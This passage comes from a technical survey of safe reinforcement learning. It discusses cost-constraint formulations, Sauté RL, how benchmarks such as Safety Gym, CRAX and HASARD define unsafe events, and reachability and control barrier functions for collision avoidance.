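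This substitute is safe but can be far too strict. B has a 2% chance of any unsafe step, well within the 5% limit, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 20, which is 400 times the substitute limit. The gap is large because B's unsafe steps are concentrated in 2% of episodes. If every episode ended at its first unsafe step, the number would always be 0 or 1 and the two quantities would be equal. The bound is useless with the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

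The survey's other conversions use the remaining budget, meaning the part of the cost limit that the agent has not yet used. Call it ηₜ. It starts at the limit d and changes after every step:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, this subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. A cap on the total cost of every episode therefore becomes a limit on each step, with dₜ = ηₜ. Under policy A, the budget falls from 25 to 5 over the episode. In one of B's bad episodes, it reaches 0 after 25 unsafe steps, and the 26th breaks the limit.

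Taking averages similarly turns the average-cost constraint into E(cₜ) ≤ E(ηₜ) at every step. Wachi and colleagues conclude that the two forms whose limits can change at each step are the most general. The form that limits average cost at each step covers both limits on average total cost, and the form that must hold with certainty covers the other two that must hold with certainty.

A designer cannot write these per-step limits down in advance as a fixed schedule. Suppose one policy is always unsafe on steps 101 to 120, and another is always unsafe on steps 501 to 520. Both satisfy a cap of 25. A fixed schedule that accepted both would have to allow a cost of 1 on all 40 of those steps, so it would also accept a third policy that is unsafe on all 40 and breaks the cap. So no fixed schedule can reproduce the cap or, by the same example, the average-cost limit.

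The survey defines the changing limits as a list of numbers, but its proofs set them equal to the remaining budget, which depends on what the policy has already done. The conversions hold only if the limits can vary in this way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form in which the limits change and must be met with certainty. It is clearer than the survey on this point, since it states that the agent learns the limit for a step only when it reaches that step.

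The conversion probably has little practical value for the average-cost constraint, because E(ηₜ) is an average over many episodes and a robot in the middle of one episode can't observe it. The robot can, however, keep count of the budget remaining in a single episode.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this count to train agents that should never exceed a total cost limit. The name is short for "safety augmented", because the method adds the remaining budget to the state. It changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone:

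1. At the start of an episode, set the remaining budget to 1, meaning 100% of the limit.
2. After each step, subtract that step's cost divided by the limit, and show the agent the result along with its usual sensor readings.
3. Give the agent its normal reward while the budget is zero or more, and a large fixed penalty instead of the reward on every step when it is negative.

Any standard algorithm can then train the agent. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the best achievable score converges to the best score under an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has a solution with a finite score, that solution stays within the limit with probability 1.

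An agent that can't see its remaining budget may do much worse than one that can. Suppose an episode has two steps and its total cost must never exceed 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the agent's action. On the second step, the agent can take a shortcut that costs 1 and earns 100, or wait and earn nothing. If it has no record of the first cost, it must always wait. If it has a record, it can take the shortcut whenever the first cost was 0, and earn 50 on average. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even in problems this small.

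They also show that the best policy under such a cap never needs to randomise, which avoids the worry about a robot that picks its route by chance. But finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. With two separate budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. The problem is much easier when costs are simple numbers. With an indicator cost and a cap of 25, the remaining budget has only 26 possible values before the cap is broken, so adding it to the state makes the state space at most 26 times larger.

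In one experiment with a simulated double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state. The agent became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and did worse at its task. In a simpler pendulum task, removing the budget from the state had little effect, because episodes started from similar positions and used up the budget at similar rates.

In that simpler task, three algorithms with the Sauté changes ran for 100 episodes per trained policy, and no episode exceeded the limit. Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. On the double pendulum, these methods kept the average within the limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. But the Sauté result is weak evidence that the probability of staying within the limit is 1, because Policy B would get through 100 episodes without a bad one about 13% of the time.

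Under Sauté RL, a few episodes exceeded the limit in a harder test with robots among hazards. The proof also requires an infinite penalty. In experiments on the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 or more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

Sauté RL also does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce them by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds. A cap may also be impossible to meet. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Castellano and colleagues worked out the smallest budget that makes a task possible when each step either does damage or does not.

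Satisfying the limit at one step also doesn't guarantee that the robot can satisfy it later. A robot that is ten steps inside a forbidden area with a remaining budget of 3 is still within its limit, but will exceed it whatever it does. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues use an emergency stop to make the limits hold during training. At each step, their agent considers only actions whose estimated cost, plus a margin for error, is within the current limit. If there are none, it stops, returns to the start and receives a penalty for the action that led to that state. The agent broke no limits in their tests, even during training. But the method assumes that an emergency stop is available and safe from every state, and a car on a motorway may not be able to stop safely.

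### What stricter limits cost in reward

Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward. The table shows by how much, using the best mix of the two routes from the previous section under each limit. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the detour has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5.

| Constraint | Share of episodes on the fast route | Average reward |
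|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 25 | 57% | 8.29 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | 5.7% | 6.23 |
| Chance of a total above 25 at most 5% | 5% | 6.20 |
| Total at most 25 in every episode | 0% | 6.00 |

About nine tenths of the loss comes from applying the limit to the worst 10% of episodes instead of the average. Requiring certainty adds little to the loss. No policy would meet a 5% limit on the chance of any unsafe step, because even the detour includes some unsafe steps.

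Cautious substitutes for a chance limit can lower the reward further. If costs are never negative and the total per run averages at most δd, the chance that the total exceeds d is at most δ, so a designer can limit the average instead of the chance. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured the loss for a battery on a simulated power network, where the total overload on the lines could exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. The substitute limited the average total overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The best policy under this limit had a reward of 4.455, compared with 4.464 under the original chance limit, a loss of only 0.2%.

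The same substitute would be useless for the robot. It would guarantee at most a 5% chance of exceeding 25 only if the average cost were at most 1.25, and even the detour costs 5. Lu and Yi avoid the substitute by calculating the chance of a violation for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. They round costs up and the budget down, so rounding errors make the result more cautious. Their guarantee covers problems with a finite number of states and assumes a solver can find the best policy once the calculation is set up.

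An agent may also fail on purpose, up to the permitted probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a delivery robot that must, in at least 60% of runs, reach a target without entering an unsafe area, while using as little drive effort as possible. The best policy under the standard formulation often gave up near the start, because doing so used almost no effort. In the simplest layout, failed runs used an average of 0.96 units of effort, compared with 16.38 for successful runs.

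Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the effort of successful runs. In a layout with scattered obstacles, this reduced the effort of a successful run from 9.21 to 7.04. It also changed the failures, which now came mostly from taking risky paths close to unsafe areas. The change is an improvement if failing to deliver is as bad as a collision, but a robot that stays near its starting point is usually harmless. A designer who cares about the difference should set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

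In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) work on the same kind of task and train the robot using a lower bound on its chance of success. The bound comes from a learned value that shrinks by the discount factor with every step before the robot reaches its target. With γ = 0.99, a robot that always succeeds after 300 steps would get a lower bound of only about 5%. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by an estimate of the shrinkage, but the result is an approximation and not a guaranteed lower bound.

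Tightening constraints doesn't always make an agent safer. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint on robots moving among many hazards, including a remaining budget in the style of Sauté RL and penalties based on the worst episodes. As they tightened the constraints in the goal task, the reward fell to almost nothing, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. This may be partly because a robot that stops inside a hazard keeps incurring cost until the episode ends.

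The results were much better on tasks where simulated animals had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Tetteh and Fleming's method earned a reward of about 2,870 with no unsafe steps in the test episodes. A standard Lagrangian method earned about 3,150 but broke the speed limit on an average of 548 steps per episode. Safe running didn't require the new method, since Lagrangian methods also achieved it when trained with a lower limit than the one used in testing.

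Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when an agent can often complete an episode that is both safe and well rewarded. A runner can do this by slowing down a little, but a robot surrounded by hazards may rarely manage it. The evidence for this is limited. At least one method kept the worst episodes within the limit in each running task, and none did in any navigation task, but another difference between the two kinds of task could explain this. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in the goal task, with one training run for each number. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes fell from 397 with 16 hazards to 41 with one, still above the limit of 25.

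## What benchmarks count as unsafe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that research groups use to compare their algorithms. In safe reinforcement learning, a benchmark's simulated environments usually come with a cost function, so a group that uses an environment unchanged accepts its designers' decision about which events count as unsafe.

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) was the model for several later benchmarks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it and added speed limits and robotic hands, while *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones, robot arms and obstacles that chase the robot. The newest of these, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), runs on graphics processors and was built mainly to make training faster. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) instead sets six tasks in the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent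 sees only what a player would see.

### Safety Gym's five elements

In Safety Gym a robot has to drive to a circle, press whichever button is lit, or push a box to a circle, while avoiding five kinds of things. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but each step inside one has a cost. Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, and the robot must not touch or move them. Pillars are rigid and fixed in place, and touching one has a cost. In the button task, pressing an unlit button also has a cost. Gremlins are fast-moving objects that the robot must avoid.

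Ray and colleagues describe these rooms as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. They distinguish the five elements by physical behaviour. A hazard doesn't obstruct the robot, a vase slides when the robot pushes it, a pillar stays put, a wrong button can look like a goal, and a gremlin moves by itself. These differences matter a lot to a control algorithm but are a poor guide to how bad each event would be. By default, every event has the same cost of 1.

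The software reports a separate cost for each kind of element, plus an overall cost. The overall cost can be either the sum of the separate costs or a single indicator, which Ray and colleagues used to train their agents.

Ji and colleagues object that an indicator cost discards information. A robot that nudges a vase and one that sends it flying both get a cost of 1, and they think the cost should depend on how fast the vase moves afterwards. They add that the learning algorithm can't tell from a single indicator when a robot has broken several rules at once. Both points seem right, but Safety-Gymnasium addresses them only partly. Its formulas for speed, leaving the permitted area and finger joint angles are also indicators.

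### Things a robot may hit or drop for free

Each task in Safety Gym has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Level 1 of the goal task includes a vase and level 1 of the push task includes a pillar, but the robot can hit either without incurring a cost. At level 2, hitting vases or pillars incurs a cost.

The exemption is a setting, and anyone who builds a room with the software can choose whether each kind of element has a cost. Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent on level 1 and then moving it to level 2, to see how quickly it adapts when the task stays the same but the safety requirements change. An agent that learned to run into the vase then has to unlearn the habit. A claim that an agent was safe on level 1 of the goal task covers only the circles on the floor.

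CRAX has a similar gap in its push task, where the robot moves a block to a goal region in a field of hazards. Only contact between the robot and a hazard has a cost, and the block passes through hazards freely, so the robot can avoid a hazard while sliding the block across it. This is harmless if the hazard is a patch of floor that would damage the robot's wheels, but not if it is a fire or a flower bed, where the block's contact matters as much as the robot's. The two higher levels are harder because the goal region moves, at speeds of 0.3 and 0.6, while the hazards stay still.

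In the hand tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, one robotic hand has to throw a ball to another. The cost depends only on the angles of certain finger joints, so a dropped ball lowers the reward but has no safety cost. This is reasonable for a rubber ball, but the same cost function would be a poor choice for a hand that passes scalpels, because a dropped scalpel could injure someone.

### The cost rules compared

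The table lists the main objects and limits that carry a cost in the five benchmarks. Safety-Gymnasium also keeps the hazards, vases, pillars, buttons and gremlins of Safety Gym. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Benchmark | What carries a cost | Moves by itself | Cost before contact | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Hazard (circle on the floor) | No | No, only inside | No |
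| Safety Gym | Vase, pillar or wrong button | No | No | No |
| Safety Gym | Gremlin | Yes | No | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Speed above a limit | – | Yes | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Finger joint outside a range | – | Yes | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Leaving the permitted area | No | No | No |
| GUARD | Hazards and chasing "ghosts" | Ghosts only | No | Same rule for both |
| HASARD | Carrying too much | – | Yes | By excess weight |
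| HASARD | Picking up a harmful item | No | No | By number of items |
| HASARD | Death of a neutral character | Yes | Only on death, at any distance | By number of deaths |
| HASARD | Lava, falls, own explosions | Some lava layouts change | Only when the agent loses health | By health lost |
| CRAX | Solid obstacle | No | No | No |
| CRAX | Pass-through cylinder | No | No, only inside | By depth |
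| CRAX | Pass-through cube | No | No, only inside | No |
| CRAX | Hazard zone under a walker's foot | No | No, only inside | By square of depth |
| CRAX | Speed above a limit | – | Yes | Not by default |
| CRAX | Body above a height limit | – | Yes | By excess height |
| CRAX | Forbidden foot on the floor | – | No | By number of feet |

The agent incurs a cost from an object in the table only when it touches or enters that object, except in HASARD's shooting tasks, where rockets and exploding barrels do harm at a distance. The rules that apply before contact are limits on the agent itself, such as its speed, and are the same whether or not anything is nearby.

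The labels can suggest otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues call the cost of CRAX's pass-through hazards "proximity-based", which sounds like a cost for coming too close. For a cylinder the formula is

c = k × max(0, 1 − d/r)

where d is the robot's distance from the hazard, r is the hazard's radius and k is a constant. The cost is k at the centre, half of k midway to the edge, and zero from the edge outwards. A robot that passes a millimetre outside the edge has the same cost as one on the far side of the arena.

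The grading does give an agent that has to cut through a hazard a much stronger reason to stay near the edge. Suppose two robots cross a cylinder at the same steady speed, one through the centre and the other along a parallel line halfway between the centre and the edge. With an indicator cost, the second robot incurs 87% of the cost of the first, because its path is shorter. With the formula above, it incurs about 54%.

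Whether this is an improvement depends on what the cylinder represents. A cost that fades towards the edge suits heat or radiation, but not a hole in the floor, where a robot just inside the edge is in as much danger as one in the middle. CRAX's cube-shaped hazards, which have the same cost throughout, fit the hole better. The highest level of the goal task mixes both shapes. The designers present this as added variety and difficulty, without tying either shape to a kind of danger.

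### Static obstacles as the default

Zhao and colleagues classify obstacles in GUARD by three physical properties. A robot may or may not be able to pass through an obstacle. The obstacle may be immovable, move only when something pushes it, or move by itself. It may also lie on a plane or float in three-dimensional space, which matters for drones and robot arms. A drone can fly over a circle on the floor, so GUARD adds floating spheres that a robot must not enter.

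The classification works well for Safety Gym's elements. A hazard is immovable and the robot can pass through it, a vase is solid and moves when pushed, a pillar is solid and immovable, and a gremlin is solid and moves by itself. But the classification doesn't include what the obstacle is or how much damage a collision would do, so a trolley and a child could both be classified as solid obstacles that move by themselves.

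GUARD's ghosts are the most aggressive obstacles in the five benchmarks. They move slowly towards the robot, and users can set their speed, whether they are solid, and the distance that triggers the chase. Ghosts follow the same cost rule as stationary hazards, so the rule doesn't distinguish between a robot driving into a stationary hazard and a ghost catching a robot that was trying to get away.

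Most environments have no hazards that move on their own, as a ghost does. Safety Gym uses gremlins only in its button task, which accounts for six of the eighteen rooms with constraints. In the other twelve, nothing that carries a cost moves unless the robot pushes it. Safety-Gymnasium also uses gremlins only in button tasks. In its two motor-racing tasks, the listed dangers are grass, roadside objects, barriers and fences, but not other cars. CRAX adopts the goal, push and circle tasks but not the button task, so its navigation tasks have no gremlins.

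Tomilin and colleagues, who introduced HASARD, object that the hazards in Safety-Gymnasium either stand still or follow predetermined paths. In two of HASARD's tasks, neutral characters wander about while the agent shoots at something else. In one of these tasks, each character heads for one of seven fixed points, and the program picks a new point at random every five seconds. This movement is still simple, but an agent can't memorise it.

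A circle on the floor is a natural first choice for an unsafe area. It is easy to place at random, it can't jam the simulation, and adding more circles makes a room harder. As a result, much of the evidence on safe reinforcement learning is about agents that avoid fixed places, while a robot in a warehouse or a car on a street has to avoid things that move.

### Limits on speed, height and joint angle

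Some rules limit how the robot moves instead of what it may touch. These limits look more like engineering requirements, so it is reasonable to ask what harm each one is meant to prevent.

In Safety-Gymnasium, simulated animals and humanoids earn more reward for running faster. Ji and colleagues at one point describe the cost as the speed itself, but their formula is an indicator that equals 1 on every step above the speed limit. A speed limit is usually a proxy for the severity of a possible crash or fall, or for stopping distance. An indicator captures these only roughly. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a robot at twice the limit has four times the energy of one at the limit, yet it incurs the same cost as a robot just above the limit.

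CRAX shows where such a limit can come from. Tomilin and colleagues take the speed that an agent with the same body reaches when it has no constraint. The limit at level 1 is equal to this speed, at level 2 it is three quarters of it, and at level 3 it is half. These are the limits in metres per second:

| Robot | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 3.21 | 2.41 | 1.60 |
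| Ant (four legs) | 2.62 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

At level 1, HalfCheetah counts as safe at 3 metres per second, while the humanoid counts as unsafe at 1.5, about the pace of a brisk walk. The limits are based on how fast each robot moves when trained without constraints, not on the risk of collisions or falls. If a better algorithm doubled the humanoid's unconstrained speed, recalculating the limit by the same rule would double its "safe" speed too. The rule makes the constraint about equally tight for every body, as the designers need. But although a robot that obeys it is slower than an unconstrained one, we can't infer from this how dangerous it is to itself or anyone else.

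The height limit in CRAX has a clearer meaning. A humanoid has to move forward while keeping low, as if under a low ceiling, and the cost grows in proportion to how far it rises above the limit. The limit falls from 1.30 metres at level 1 to 1.00 metre at level 3. But it applies to the robot's centre of mass, whereas a real ceiling limits the highest point of the body, so a humanoid that crouches with its head up could satisfy the rule and still hit the ceiling. The simulation also has no physical ceiling, so a robot that stands up straight only gets a higher cost. The level 1 limit is fairly loose. When Tomilin and colleagues tried two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO still ended up within the benchmark's usual cost limit, though SAC exceeded it.

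In Safety-Gymnasium's hand tasks, the forefinger can swing 20 degrees to either side, but swinging more than 10 degrees incurs a cost. A stricter version also restricts two other joints of the finger, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees but have to stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Each permitted range is the middle half of the joint's full range. The limits may be meant to reduce wear, which is a sensible reason to keep joints away from their end stops. But using the same fraction for every joint suggests that the limits were chosen for convenience, and an angle of 11 degrees incurs the same cost as one of 20.

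The rule in CRAX's lift task is the hardest to connect to any harm. A six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two specified feet off the floor at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3. Each forbidden foot adds to the cost at every time step it touches the floor. Tomilin and colleagues say the purpose is to force unusual gaits, though one could also imagine a robot with damaged legs. The task is a good test of whether an algorithm can learn to walk under a restriction, but that restriction could just as well be about style as safety.

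All these rules are valid mathematical constraints. The problem is reporting the percentage of benchmark tasks in which an algorithm was safe, because that percentage counts avoiding obstacles and lifting feet together.

### Damage and death in HASARD

HASARD measures harm more directly than the others because Doom already tracks health. In one task the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave, and its cost is the health it loses by falling. Drops of up to 96 units, the game's measure of distance, do no damage. Each unit beyond that takes away a tenth of a health point, so a drop of 196 units has a cost of 10. In another task the agent jumps between platforms above lava and loses one health point for every step it stands in the lava.

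The cost can also depend on how the harm came about. In a task about collecting weapons, the agent incurs a cost when it carries more than its capacity. If it picks up a weapon that takes it 50% over, the cost is 0.5 on that step and 0.05 on every later step until its load changes. Most of the penalty for a brief overload therefore comes from picking up the weapon, but the later costs add up to more if the agent keeps the same load for more than ten further steps.

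The rules for harm to others are cruder. In two tasks, the agent has to avoid hurting neutral characters, in one while firing rockets at enemies and in the other while shooting at explosive barrels. The benchmark's description refers to harming neutrals, but the formulas count only deaths. At level 1 of the rocket task, a neutral character has 60 health points, and a blast that removes 59 of them adds no cost because the cost of 1 applies only when the character dies.

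The barrel task puts harm to others and harm to oneself in the same formula:

c = (neutral characters killed) + 0.04 × (health the agent loses)

The agent starts with 100 health points. Losing 25 of them adds as much cost as killing one neutral character, and losing all of them adds as much as killing four. The toughest neutral character also has 100 points, but an explosion that takes 99 points from that character adds no cost, while one that takes 99 points from the agent adds 3.96. An agent that follows this formula should prefer to stand well back and let neutral characters be wounded, as long as they survive.

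The formula has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, and the number 0.04 sets that weight. Tomilin and colleagues probably didn't intend it as a moral judgement, and real rescue robots won't be trained on Doom. An overall indicator, as in Safety Gym, also weighs harms, though less visibly, because it treats colliding with a gremlin and pressing a wrong button as equally bad.

### People

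Ray and colleagues begin by stating that robots which interact with humans should never injure them while exploring. Their first example of a safety concern is physical harm to people from robots and self-driving cars. None of Safety Gym's five elements represents a person, though. A gremlin comes closest, since it moves by itself and the robot must not touch it.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their study of Safety-Gymnasium, their own benchmark, has not fully integrated safety constraints about humans, which they call "paramount in human-AI collaboration". They also warn that results from their simulated tasks may have limited transfer to complex safety-critical applications. The benchmark's building-site tasks, which an agent has to solve from camera images, include machines to operate, other robots, exhaust fans and fuel drums, but no builders are listed among the dangers.

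Adding a human figure with the same cost rule as a pillar would do little to close this gap. A constraint about people might depend on how hard the robot presses against someone, or on whether the person expects the robot to move. The formulas in these benchmarks have no variable for either. HASARD's neutral characters at least have health and can die, but they then reappear at a random place.

### Why the rules are so simple

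Safety Gym's designers had practical reasons for keeping its rules simple. Ray and colleagues write that earlier papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were most promising. With a shared set of rooms and a plain count of unsafe steps, two groups can compare results without having to agree on whether hitting a vase is worse than hitting a pillar. The layout of the rooms changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't do well by memorising one safe path.

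Speed is another reason, and the main one for CRAX. On the tasks Tomilin and colleagues compared, CRAX simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium does at its fastest. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that it would have taken almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

The number of training runs affects how far a comparison can be trusted, because training the same algorithm twice can produce quite different agents. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm up to 20 times and calculated how uncertain the average score would be with fewer runs. With three runs, the number Ray and colleagues used in 2019, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average. With five, it extended 22%. A detailed cost function on a slow simulator could therefore leave researchers with a better definition of harm but too few runs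 to tell reliably which algorithm causes less of it.

Using a faster simulator can also limit what a benchmark represents. The fast physics engine behind CRAX doesn't yet support some types of collision between rigid bodies, and Tomilin and colleagues note that this restricts the scenarios they can build.

Simple rules also let designers adjust the difficulty of the task and of the constraint separately. Safety Gym's level 0 lets researchers check that a robot can learn the task before they add anything to avoid. In CRAX, each task varies mainly one thing between levels, such as the number of hazards, the gaps between them or the speed limit. If an algorithm fails at level 3, its developers know what changed. With a realistic street scene, they would have to find out whether the traffic, the road layout or the definition of a collision caused the failure.

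These are good reasons for a tool that compares algorithms, and I-beams and crash-test dummies are simplifications too. But the designers chose the levels to suit current algorithms, which is a weakness. Tomilin and colleagues wanted tasks that were neither immediately solvable nor hopeless, and a task can be adjusted to meet that standard without becoming any more or less dangerous.

HASARD also requires that an agent always be able to avoid every cost. In the rocket task, for example, an agent that never fires harms nobody. This condition makes the scores easy to interpret, since any cost comes from something the agent did. It would be harder to guarantee in a room with gremlins or ghosts, which can run into a robot that is standing still.

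## Collisions that can no longer be avoided

Whether an agent can still avoid a cost depends on its speed as well as its position. Suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a wall, driving straight at it at 2 m/s, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². A robot braking at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b), which is 2 metres here. Even if the robot brakes fully from now on, it will hit the wall after one second, still moving at 1 m/s. If it had been moving at 1 m/s from the same position, it could have stopped in half a metre.

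At this moment the contact cost is zero in both cases, although a collision is already certain in one of them. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that seems to break no constraint can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

### The safe set

The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions still avoids every unsafe event. For the robot facing the wall, these are the states in which v²/2 is no more than the distance to the wall. The states outside the set are those in which an unsafe event is happening or is bound to happen.

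States from which a collision can no longer be avoided have several names. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term in its title, and Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call them irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) call the safe set the viability kernel in *Safe Value Functions*. Thomas and colleagues point out that a designer should only have to list the unsafe events, because working out which other states lead to them requires knowing how the system moves.

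LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, uses the same braking model and shows that the doomed region grows with the square of the speed. If the robot could stop instantly, no state outside the obstacles would be doomed. A collision can also become certain long before it happens. In one of LaValle's examples, a small aircraft flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If it has no way to avoid crashing once inside, every state in the cave is doomed, and so is any state outside from which the aircraft can't avoid flying in.

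### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the safe set from a model of the system's motion. It starts with a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. For the robot, h can be minus the distance to the wall, so it is −1.5 now and would be positive if the robot could pass through the wall's surface. The value of a state is the highest h that the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible:

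V(s) = minimum over policies of [ maximum over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ) ]

The safe set consists of the states where V(s) ≤ 0. (Some papers, including *CrossSafe* (2026), reverse the signs, so that positive values are safe.) Unlike the total cost in a CMDP, V does not add anything up. It records only the worst moment. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation that makes it computable:

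V(s) = max{ h(s), minimum over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. The classical method divides the states into a grid, sets V equal to h everywhere, and applies the equation repeatedly until V stops changing.

Each pass covers another half second, so the value for the robot at 2 m/s rises from −1.5 to −0.625, 0, 0.375 and finally 0.5, which means the robot is half a metre short of the distance it needs. For the robot at 1 m/s, V settles at −1 because it can stop with a metre to spare. In this simple case, the final value is V = v²/2 − x, where v is the robot's speed and x is its distance to the wall.

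The method can also account for disturbances such as wind by assuming that the worst disturbance within stated limits occurs at every moment. A state then counts as safe only if no disturbance within those limits can force a violation.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function keeps an agent inside a safe set once someone has found one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function B that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and for which some available action always satisfies

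dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while the agent is far inside the set, but it must stop falling at the edge. Under some smoothness conditions, an agent that starts inside and always obeys the inequality never leaves.

Engineers can use the inequality as a filter on a policy's actions, much like the correcting layer of Dalal and colleagues. If an action breaks the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

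For the robot, a suitable barrier is B = x − v²/2, which is −V. With α(B) = B, the inequality limits the robot's acceleration to at most B/v − 1:

| Distance to wall | Speed | B | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 2.5 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |
| 1.5 m | 2 m/s | −0.5 | −1.25 m/s² (impossible) |

In the last row, the filter requires more braking than the robot can produce. A barrier function can keep a robot from entering such a state, but it can't prevent a collision once the robot is there.

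The distance x alone would not work directly as the barrier. It changes at a rate of −v, and the brakes can't change v instantly, so the inequality contains no action for the filter to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe how to build a better barrier by simulating an evasive manoeuvre from the current state and taking the smallest safety margin along the way. With hard braking as the manoeuvre and distance as the margin, this again gives x − v²/2 for this robot. But a car can also swerve, and a barrier built from braking alone treats a state as unsafe if only swerving would avoid the collision.

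### Whether contact costs miss the coming collision

A contact cost can account for an unavoidable collision before it happens, depending on how the specification uses the cost. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second, a collision costs 1, and γ = 0.99. The robot at 2 m/s will collide in ten steps even if it brakes fully, so its expected future cost is about 0.90. The robot at 1 m/s has an expected future cost of zero if it brakes. A constraint on total future cost therefore counts the coming collision, and an algorithm with an accurate estimate of that cost can distinguish the two states.

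In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in general that the expected future cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy never commits a violation from that state onwards. But this cost depends on the policy. A robot moving at 1 m/s also has a high expected future cost if its policy never brakes, even though it is well inside the safe set. To learn whether a collision is unavoidable, we need the future cost under the safest policy.

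The robot at 2 m/s satisfies a limit on contact at each step now and for most of the next second. If the limit has to hold throughout the episode, the policy eventually breaks it, but by then no action can prevent the collision. A filter that checked only the next step would let the robot keep its speed until it was 0.2 metres from the wall, but it needs to start braking at 2 metres. To prevent the collision, the filter would have to look 2 seconds, or 20 steps, ahead, which is how long the robot takes to stop.

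A penalty for contact alone can also be enough. Thomas and colleagues consider an agent that, after a violation, receives a penalty of C on every step forever. If every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps and nothing is left to chance, the best policy never leaves the safe set as long as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10, but about 151 if H is 500, because discounting shrinks a distant violation. So a contact penalty that works for the robot and the wall might be far too small for the aircraft in the cave. Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result under mild assumptions. Some finite penalty on failure is always enough, and any larger one works too, although it is often impossible to calculate the smallest.

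These results describe the best policy. An algorithm may not find it, and the agent may still crash many times while it learns. Thomas and colleagues reduce failures during learning by having the agent learn a model of the robot's motion and use it to simulate ten steps ahead. In tests where a violation meant that a simulated robot fell over or hit its head, their agent had far fewer violations than several methods without such a model.

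A cost limit above zero is a separate problem, because it permits some collisions however accurately the agent predicts them. Ganai, Gong and colleagues object to cost budgets for collision avoidance for this reason. Replacing the contact cost with a cost for leaving the safe set would warn the agent earlier, but it wouldn't correct a limit that is too high.

### A learned safe set in emergency driving

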